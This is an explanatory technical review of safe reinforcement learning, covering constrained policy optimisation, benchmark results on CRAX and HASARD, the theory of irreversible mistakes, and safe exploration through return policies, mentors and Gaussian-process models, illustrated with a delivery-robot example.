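When every policy in the trust region is over budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows. If the delivery robot starts with 50 per cent fast trips and $\delta$ is 0.01, it can move by about 7 percentage points per update. Recovery steps take it to 43, 36 and 29 per cent, and the fourth update stops at 25 per cent. The robot doesn't overshoot, because one trip has no effect on the next and the cost prediction is exact. But it still has to estimate the crash rate, and 1,000 trips at the budgeted crash rate produce five crashes on average, with a standard deviation of about two.

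Recovery steps can also trap the learner in a poor policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with a budget of zero. Entering a certain state earns a reward, and the controller can then take a harmless or a costly action. The best policy always enters and takes the harmless action. But as long as CPO's policy has some probability of taking the costly action, entering more often would raise the expected cost, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. A learner that starts by entering half the time can earn at most half the available reward.

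### How loose the guarantee is

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact CPO update satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one. With a step size $\delta$ of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is

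$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99}{0.0001}\,\epsilon \approx 1400\,\epsilon.$$

If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows an excess of 140, which is more than even the worst policy could reach. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require $\epsilon$ to be below 0.0007 in every state, including states the robot almost never visits.

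The bound describes the worst case, and actual violations are usually much smaller. But it does not support the claim in the paper's related-work section that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. The abstract's phrase, "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", is more accurate, though the bound allows an excess of up to 140. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that guarantees constraint satisfaction if the first policy is within budget and the advantage estimates are exact. They don't use it in practice because its steps would be too small when the discount factor is close to 1.

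### Adding the remaining budget to the state

*Saute RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) aims for almost-sure safety instead of a limit on the average cost. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state and penalises the learner once the budget runs out. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the modified problem.

In their Car Goal task, a simulated car drives to goals past hazards. The table gives the costs they measured during training.

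| Method | Task score | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of runs | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The methods that limit average cost had many runs with three times the mean cost, while almost no Sauté runs incurred any cost, though its score was slightly lower. Later results for Sauté are much less favourable. On the CRAX benchmark, described below, it kept within the budget in only 6 of 24 tasks. The outcome depended on how it discounted the remaining budget. With a discount factor of 0.95, the constraint had little effect. With 0.999, Sauté stayed within the constraint but earned little or negative reward on two of the three tasks tested.

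### What the benchmarks count as cost

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave researchers a shared set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around an arena and avoids hazards. Ji and colleagues extended it in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, which adds speed limits, camera images and more robots. Both run on CPUs, which limits how much training researchers can do.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation to graphics processors and made it 25 to 180 times as fast at peak. It has eight tasks with three levels of difficulty. In Point Goal, a small rolling robot drives to one goal after another, and in Point Push it pushes a block to a goal. In other tasks, a humanoid walks within a speed limit or beneath a low ceiling, a six-legged robot has to keep certain feet off the ground, and a robot arm reaches for a target without crossing hazards.

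The budget is 25 cost units per episode in every task, but what a unit measures differs between tasks. In Point Circle, the robot earns reward for circling at a set radius and incurs a cost while outside a boundary. At the hardest level, a policy trained without a constraint stayed outside for the whole eight-second episode and had a cost of about 99, so a budget of 25 allows about two seconds out of bounds. If each step above the humanoid's speed limit adds one unit of cost, the same budget allows 0.4 seconds of speeding in a 30-second episode. In Point Goal, some hazards are zones the robot can drive through, with a cost that grows towards the centre, so 25 units could come from one long crossing or many short ones.

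A score below 25 therefore doesn't correspond to a particular number of accidents. Safety-Gymnasium studies also commonly use a budget of 25, but Wagner and colleagues object that even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable in a truly safety-critical application.

HASARD (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses the engine of the video game Doom and gives the learner only first-person images. The cost budget appears to be about 50 in three of the six tasks and 5 in the others, judging by where the costs of the Lagrangian methods settle. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at moving targets, and each neutral bystander it kills adds one unit of cost, so a budget of 5 allows five deaths per one-minute episode. In Volcanic Venture, 50 units correspond to about 1.4 seconds of standing on lava.

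### Which methods kept the budget

Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps on all 24 combinations of task and level in CRAX, with ten runs each. In the table, a method wins if it has the highest reward among the methods whose average cost was below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Within budget (of 24) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
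| PPOLag | Learns a multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Sets the multiplier by PID control | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while over budget | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits cost within a trust region | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

This ranking is partly due to chance. A method that uses its whole budget ends up with an average cost very near 25, so small errors determine whether it lands above or below the limit. All five of PPOPID's failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. PPOCost's failures were more serious, with costs up to 418, as expected when the same fixed penalty is used for every task.

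PPOLag stayed within the budget most reliably, but its reward was much lower as a result. The next table shows rewards at the hardest level, with costs in brackets.

| Task | PPO | PPOLag | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.7 (193) | 7.0 (19) | 56.0 (24) | 63.6 (27) |
| Point Push | 49.5 (461) | 5.8 (25) | 13.9 (26) | 40.8 (24) |
| Robot arm | 206 (106) | 18.5 (23) | 47.5 (21) | 125 (24) |
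| Humanoid speed limit | 2,583 (607) | 844 (15) | 856 (20) | 79 (5) |
| Six-legged walk | 15.6 (136) | 0.0 (1) | 0.1 (1) | 0.0 (1) |

PPOLag earned between zero and a third of the reward that unconstrained PPO earned. FOCOPS earned more than 80 per cent of PPO's reward in Point Push but barely moved in the walking tasks. All three constrained methods were safe on the six-legged walk because they achieved almost nothing.

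Safety constraints do not account for all of the lost reward. In Point Goal, P3O and FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as PPO, which had no constraint, so PPO was evidently far from the best possible policy. Tomilin and colleagues also found that reducing the clipping range, a general PPO setting, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward in the easiest version of Point Push from 25 to 81, with the cost still at the budget. Comparisons of safe learning methods can therefore depend on how well researchers tuned the underlying learner.

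The results on HASARD are better at the easiest level. There PPOPID had costs close to the budget in all six tasks.

| Task | PPO reward (cost) | PPOPID reward (cost) | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 (109) | 9.0 (50) | 93% |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 (173) | 45.2 (51) | 88% |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 (52) | 38.2 (4.9) | 75% |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 (41) | 43.3 (5.0) | 55% |
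| Precipice Plunge | 243 (476) | 232 (44) | 95% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 (14) | 26.5 (5.3) | 89% |

The underlying learner mattered here too. When Tomilin and colleagues combined the same PID multiplier with TRPO, an older policy gradient method, the cost in Precipice Plunge was 299 instead of 44.

They also compared PPOPID with a human player. At the hardest level, the human scored higher in every task at a similar or lower cost, with more than twice the reward in Remedy Rush (36.9 against 13.5). In that task the lights go out at intervals, and none of the algorithms learned to fetch the night-vision goggles first. The comparison involves one player and ten episodes per task, but it shows that much more reward was available within the budget. Training on easier levels first nearly tripled PPOPID's reward in Remedy Rush for the same amount of training.

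### A budget of zero

Wagner and colleagues tested eleven methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the budget set to zero. Since cost can't be negative, a Lagrange multiplier can then only rise. If it starts low, the learner may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it can't come back down. Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. The share was 75 per cent in the experiments; at 100 per cent, SB-TRPO would be the same as CPO.

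The table shows a selection of results for Point Goal.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| PID Lagrangian | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

SB-TRPO had the best compromise in this list, but nearly a third of its episodes included a violation. CPO was safer but failed at the task. In Point Goal, none of the eleven methods kept more than 88 per cent of episodes free of cost, although several reached 99 or 100 per cent in easier tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates are part of the cause, which would affect all of these methods.

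HASARD also has a zero-budget version, in which a violation ends the episode or erases most of the agent's progress. PPOLag earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks because it had learned to stand still. The exception was Precipice Plunge, where it learned to climb down a cave almost without falling.

### Violations during training

Final scores don't include constraint violations during training. On CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods were over budget on average during training at the easiest level. P3O, which had the most wins, had the largest violations on seven of the eight tasks. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its final policy had a cost of 19 and counted as safe, but its average excess during training was larger than the entire budget. Training lasted 500 million steps, or about 250,000 full episodes of 2,000 steps, so P3O's total excess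 was more than 6 million cost units.

On every task where PPOPID or PPOLag violated the budget, PPOPID violated it less, which fits the purpose of PID control. Sootla and colleagues had found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian learning on their tasks, even after considerable tuning, so the benefit seems to depend on the task. All four methods clearly violated the budget in Point Push and Point Circle. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

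None of these methods has a model of the hazards, so they all learn the cost of an action from the costs that follow it. If the delivery robot has no crashes in a batch of trips, its estimated cost is zero, and both CPO and a Lagrangian learner will move it towards the fast route. These algorithms solve the problem of finding a final policy that stays within a cost budget, which is different from exploring safely.

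Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they place safe exploration outside the scope of their work. This assumption is reasonable for most of the experiments above, because if all the crashes are simulated, only the final policy's cost matters. Five hundred million steps of the humanoid amount to 87 days of uninterrupted walking, which hardly anyone would attempt with a physical robot even if falls did no damage.

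The answer depends on the simulator having the same hazards as the real system and on the controller not learning after it leaves the simulator. If it keeps learning on the real machine, for instance to adjust to worn brakes, it again discovers costs by incurring them. A final policy that exactly meets its cost budget also has no margin for differences between the simulator and the real system. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards at deployment even for their own method, since it still violated constraints in the simulator where it was trained.

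## Why trial and error fails when mistakes cannot be undone

A learner that must crash to discover what causes crashes will have more of them as the safety target gets stricter, because it needs more trips to check the target. The delivery robot's owner needs about 600 crash-free trips to check a budget of 0.005, since a robot with exactly that crash probability would complete 598 trips without a crash just under 5 per cent of the time ($0.995^{598}$). On the fast route, that many trips would bring about 12 crashes. Even on a route with a crash probability of 0.001, a fifth of the budget, the robot has a 45 per cent chance of failing the test by crashing at least once in 598 trips.

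Testing a route against a target of one crash per million trips would take three million trips, or 82 years at 100 trips a day. On the fast route, the robot would crash 60,000 times in that many trips. The owner would notice that danger much sooner, but might not notice a smaller excess risk. A route with ten crashes per million trips has ten times the target crash rate, yet the robot would make 100,000 trips on average before its first crash.

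Crashes also continue after the learner has found the better route, at about one in a thousand trips if the robot still picks at random one time in ten. Suppose that a crash is now final and the owner has no replacement. The robot then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 trips and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learners that nobody returns to a starting state, gives the general formula. If $\rho_k$ is the risk of an irreversible failure at step $k$, the chance of avoiding one for $t$ steps is

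$$\prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-\rho_k).$$

This tends to zero whenever the risk stays above some fixed level.

The designer can reduce exploration toward zero over time. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the robot takes the fast route on trip $k$. The robot has a positive chance of surviving forever only if the $p_k$ add up to a finite number, in which case it takes the fast route only finitely often. But Q-learning's guarantee requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state forever, so no schedule can provide both that guarantee and a chance of surviving forever. This conflict may not matter for a long time. With $p_k = 1/k$, the robot would take the fast route about 14 times in a million trips, and its chance of surviving them all is 75 per cent. If an action always destroys the robot, however, the robot cannot survive trying it even once.

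### Guarantees that assume a way back

Theorists usually evaluate learning by regret, the total return lost during learning compared with a reference policy. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, in which case the average loss per step goes to zero. Most guarantees of sublinear regret assume either that someone regularly resets the learner to a starting state or that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the learner can reach every state from every other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, because the learner can recover from every mistake.

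Recent theory still relies on the assumption that mistakes can be undone. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret using environments chosen to be hard to learn. Even in these environments, which are trees of states, the learner can always return from a leaf to the root and try another branch.

Resets limit the damage from a fatal action to one episode, but the learner still has to take such actions to find out about them. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), an invalid action ends the episode with no reward. The hardest case has $N$ actions at the first step, only one of them valid, and a reward of 1 for each of the $H$ steps in a successful episode. Over $T$ episodes, the worst-case expected regret of any algorithm is at least

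$$\frac{H}{4}\,\min\{T, N\}.$$

With 40 untested actions, that is the reward of ten whole episodes.

### Heaven or Hell

Without resets or ergodicity, a learner may face a choice that no algorithm can reliably get right. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

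Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0. A learner that takes action 1 with probability $p$ ends up in Hell with probability $p$ if action 1 is the bad one, and with probability $1-p$ if action 2 is. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so in the corresponding case the learner's expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $(T-1)/2$, which grows linearly with $T$.

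If the problem also has an action that keeps the learner where it is and gives a reward of 0.6 per step, a learner that always takes this action never ends up in Hell. It receives 0.4 less per step than one that goes to Heaven, so its regret also grows in proportion to $T$. Survival can therefore be guaranteed in this problem even though high reward cannot. The delivery robot was in the same position when its owner confined it to the slow route.

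One response is to measure performance only from the learner's present situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its value approaches the best value still available to it. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to do this on average over time, so it can make serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can meet either standard by entering a bad state it can never leave, because every policy does equally badly there.

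### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that even this forgiving standard leads to disaster. Scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let the value of a policy be the discounted average of its future rewards. Their main theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer can simulate, including random ones.
- The real environment has no Heaven, meaning that no course of action brings the value ever closer to 1.

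Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its normal capacity.

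The proof first shows that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose that in some recurring situation it tries a certain plan $n$ times and then never again. Imagine another environment that matches the real one until the plan is tried once more, after which all rewards are 1 forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it never makes the extra attempt in either. The best available value in the imagined environment is 1, but the agent's value keeps falling short of 1 by some margin because the real environment has no Heaven. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the first condition.

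If destruction stays accessible, the agent will therefore infinitely often carry out the plan that risks it. The agent survives each attempt with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, its chance of surviving 50 attempts is at most 36 per cent, and its chance of surviving 500 is at most 0.004 per cent. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, in which either the event happens or opportunities for it become too rare to have a positive long-run frequency.

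Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers agents that make random choices, and they cite one, Inq, that explores at random and is strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no strongly asymptotically optimal policy exists for the class of all deterministic computable environments. Their result covers only policies that always choose the same action after the same history, so the theorem still applies to agents like Inq.

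The more serious objection is that nobody needs a controller to do well in every computable environment. Some of these environments, such as one where the thousandth jump off a roof brings permanent bliss, can reasonably be ignored by an engineer. Cohen and colleagues accept this in their own lives. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

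An agent with a prior belief about which worlds are likely can stop exploring for the same reason. In an example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another action gives 0 forever with probability one half, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103, and the value of another attempt is at most 0.46. The agent then does better to stop trying, although it gives up asymptotic optimality.

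Incapacitation also means something different for a simple controller. Cohen and colleagues note that one wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. If a delivery robot works behind barriers that make a fatal crash impossible, its designer has succeeded. The theorem gives no time limit, so it can't show that a particular robot will fail within its working life. It is best read as a reason not to make asymptotic optimality the goal of safe exploration.

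### Keeping a way home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) propose instead that the learner should always be likely to be able to return to where it started. They compare this to a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who keeps it low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off.

The learner starts with a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall time, then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if some return policy satisfies

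$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{reach home} \mid P,\ \pi_o \text{ until recall, then } \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

In an ergodic MDP, every policy is safe at every safety level $\delta$. The user chooses $\delta$ because fixing it at exactly 1 would usually rule out every policy, since almost any physical system has a small chance of breaking.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler definitions of safety fail. One labels each state and action as safe or unsafe, but the danger can depend on how often the learner uses them, so the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. If a worn bridge has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, a robot has a 98 per cent chance of crossing once safely but only a 13 per cent chance of crossing a hundred times without a collapse.

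The definition above requires one return policy for the whole belief, because a way home could exist in each possible MDP without the learner knowing which one to take. In one of their examples, the return path goes through one of two states with equal probability, and the learner doesn't know which. It can be certain that a way home exists and still have no return policy it can trust.

The remaining shortcut is to average the possible MDPs and plan using the averaged model. Suppose a gate on a robot's only route home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to pass through the gate has a 50 per cent chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying will eventually get home. In reality, a locked gate stays locked however often the robot tries, so the robot has a 50 per cent chance of never getting home.

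Under Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition of safety, deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. They turn the formula into a map whose passages are open or closed depending on the values, and the learner's belief gives every choice of values equal probability. At least one choice leaves a way home exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast general test for safe policies would also solve 3SAT.

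To get around this, they use a stricter condition that a planner can check efficiently. The planner works with the averaged model after all, but subtracts a charge for uncertainty each time the learner takes an action whose outcome it doesn't know:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability. If the gate is open with probability $p$, the charge is $-2p(1-p)$. The planner's estimate $v$ of the chance of getting home through the gate then satisfies

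$$v = -2p(1-p) + p + (1-p)\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 2p - 1.$$

At $p = 0.8$ the estimate is 0.6, so the planner assumes a 40 per cent chance of failure instead of 20. At $p = 0.5$ it treats the gate as useless. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that such estimates never overstate the chance of getting home, provided the belief is right. The planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best way home from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP that rewards exploration and keeps the estimated chance of return above $\delta$.

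They tested the method on simulated Martian terrain, an area of 2 by 1 kilometres divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. It measured the surrounding heights from a distance. The table shows how much each version reduced the uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

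| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The learner without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A learner with a constraint of 0.98 in the averaged model, but no penalty for uncertainty, did no better. In randomly generated grid worlds, the safety constraint also increased the share of the map that the learner explored. A stranded learner learns nothing more, so safety and exploration conflict less than the delivery robot's choice between two routes suggests.

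The guarantee has gaps. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as home, so the 2 per cent allowance applies to each plan and a long run can use it many times. The method also depends on learning about places before visiting them, as the rover did by measuring slopes from a distance. A delivery robot can't measure the probability of a crash from a distance. Finally, a robot that injures a pedestrian and then drives back to its depot still meets the guarantee, because it has returned home. The method counts the injury as irreversible only if the designer includes it in the state, so that being at the depot after an injury is a different state from being there without one.

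### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues group the known approaches to the Heaven or Hell problem by what they assume: that the learner can recover from its errors, has prior knowledge of what is safe, or can get help. A reset or a simulator makes errors recoverable. Prior knowledge may be a policy known to be safe, from which the learner explores outward. A mentor helps by showing the learner what to do in its current state, so that it can learn about a dangerous action without taking it.

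The mentor is useful only if the learner can apply an answer to more than one state, because a real controller almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption they need local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids a catastrophe, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in that state. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

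$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert.$$

If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two states.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that even with a mentor who is always safe, a learner's worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1 if its number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own correct action. With $L = 1$, a million steps and 30,000 sections, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 120,000. But a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 29,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the whole run is about 2 per cent.

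The learner therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a limited class, simple enough to learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. Under this condition, the algorithm in the 2025 paper works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The learner finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help as a precaution and the mentor chose that action.
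3. If that state is further away than a threshold, the learner asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving its proposals.

With $n$ numbers describing the state, the threshold is $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner disagrees with the mentor about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ times. Each disagreement adds a risk of at most $L$ times the threshold, so the total added risk is about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. A catastrophe can cost at most all the reward of the run, which is $T$ if each step pays at most 1. Regret therefore grows no faster than

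$$T \times T^{-1/(2n+2)} = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The number of queries has a bound with the same exponent. Both bounds are sublinear, so the learner comes close to the mentor's average reward and asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares the learner with a mentor who makes a separate run from the same starting state, so a learner in Hell doesn't satisfy it merely by doing as well as possible there.

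The dimension $n$ has a large effect on these bounds. The table again leaves out constants, so it shows only how the numbers scale.

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a query, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

At ten decisions per second, $10^{12}$ steps take over 3,000 years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large. They also note that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, and that result assumes all errors are recoverable. The heavy dependence on dimension thus comes from learning by similarity between states and is not specific to catastrophes.

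Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, uses a different rule for deciding when to ask. It keeps a belief over possible environments and mentor policies, and it hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its chance of asking goes to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation. That situation is wherever Mentee has ended up, so the guarantee has the same loophole. Cohen and colleagues also say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, since it might still enter a trap by generalising badly when it acts on its own.

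Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7 per cent of steps. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm only imitates its mentor and never observes rewards, so it has no comparable way to outperform the mentor.

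### How well a real mentor fits

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. Suppose a human mentor causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps on average. Over a million steps, the mentor has about a 0.005 per cent chance of avoiding one, and a learner that does no worse meets the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

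The model also assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. A backup driver who brakes for an obstacle one day and swerves around it the next violates this assumption. The learner could treat the driver's mood or tiredness as part of the state, but it can't observe these, and each addition would raise $n$. The proof doesn't cover a mentor who answers inconsistently, though the method may still be safe, especially if both answers are.

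A learner that asks for help needs the answer before it has to act. Moldovan and Abbeel report a communication delay of 16.6 minutes between Earth and the Mars rover. A rover can stand still and wait, but a helicopter hit by an unfamiliar gust can't. Stopping a car on a motorway to ask for help may itself cause a crash.

The number of questions also matters. If ten numbers describe the state and the robot makes ten decisions per second, the bound allows about five questions per second for the first million steps, which no person could answer. For a plant operator who sets a reactor's temperature once an hour from two relevant measurements, the same formula gives about 1,900 questions in the first year, or about five a day. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data could reduce this number further.

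Recognising unfamiliar states may be the hardest requirement to meet. The algorithm needs an exact measure of the distance between states and assumes that the learner observes the state fully. To a camera, black ice may look just like a wet road, where the mentor has already shown that it is safe to keep driving. The learner would then treat the ice as familiar and not ask the mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build, and state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

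A supervisor could instead watch the learner and block dangerous actions without waiting to be asked. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the supervisor can recognise danger as it arises, but they doubt that people always can. A person may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complex or unfamiliar to think of, and may not recognise it when a machine starts it.

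## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

A learner without a mentor can still avoid disaster if its designer already knows one safe way to behave. The learner starts with that behaviour and uses a model with error bars to work out which other behaviours would be safe even in the worst case consistent with its data. It tries some of them, updates the model and repeats. As the error bars shrink, the learner can show that more behaviours are safe.

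Suppose the delivery robot's owner knows that the slow route never leads to a crash but knows nothing about the fast one. The budget is 0.005 crashes per trip. Even if every fast trip ended in a crash, the robot could take the fast route on one trip in 200 and stay within the budget, and those trips would provide data on the fast route's crash probability. The table assumes that 2 per cent of fast trips end in a crash, and shows the largest share of all trips that could use the fast route given a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that probability.

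| Fast trips so far | Crashes | Upper limit on crash probability | Allowed share of fast trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.2% | 22% |

The share approaches 25 per cent, the best possible under this budget, and stays below it as long as the upper limit is correct. A learner that often recalculates the limit needs wider error bars, so that all its limits are likely to hold at once. By the last row, the robot has crashed 200 times without violating its budget, because the budget restricts only the expected number of crashes per trip.

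Under a strict ban on crashes, the robot would have to use nearby measurements to judge whether the fast route is safe before driving on it. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that a learner can't expand its safe region in this way without assuming some continuity, meaning that similar situations have similar outcomes. They also point out that the learner can collect data only inside the region and can enlarge the region only with a better model. Exploration ends when neither the region nor the model can improve further, even if there is more safe territory outside the region.

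### SafeMDP and the Martian crater

In 2015, Sui and colleagues applied the idea to Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a system's best setting by testing a few settings and modelling the rest. Their safe version tests only settings that the model shows to be above a safety threshold, and researchers later used it to tune a quadrotor's controller. The learner can test any setting it has certified at any time, whereas a robot exploring new places has to travel to each one and back.

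Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added the travel. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the learner knows where each action leads but not which places are safe. It models the unknown safety feature with a Gaussian process, which gives every place $s$ an estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The error bars are

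$$\mu(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s),$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the learner is.

Turchetta and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rover exploring real Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of 0.47 metres per square. Suppose the model predicts a rise of 0.30 metres to the next square. With $\beta = 2$ and a standard deviation of 0.05, the worst plausible rise is 0.37 metres, so the step is allowed. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it is 0.51 metres, so the rover has to gather more data first.

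A new square must meet three conditions before the rover may enter it:

- The worst plausible slope on the way in is within the limit.
- The rover can reach the square directly from the region it has already certified.
- A certified route leads back from the square to that region.

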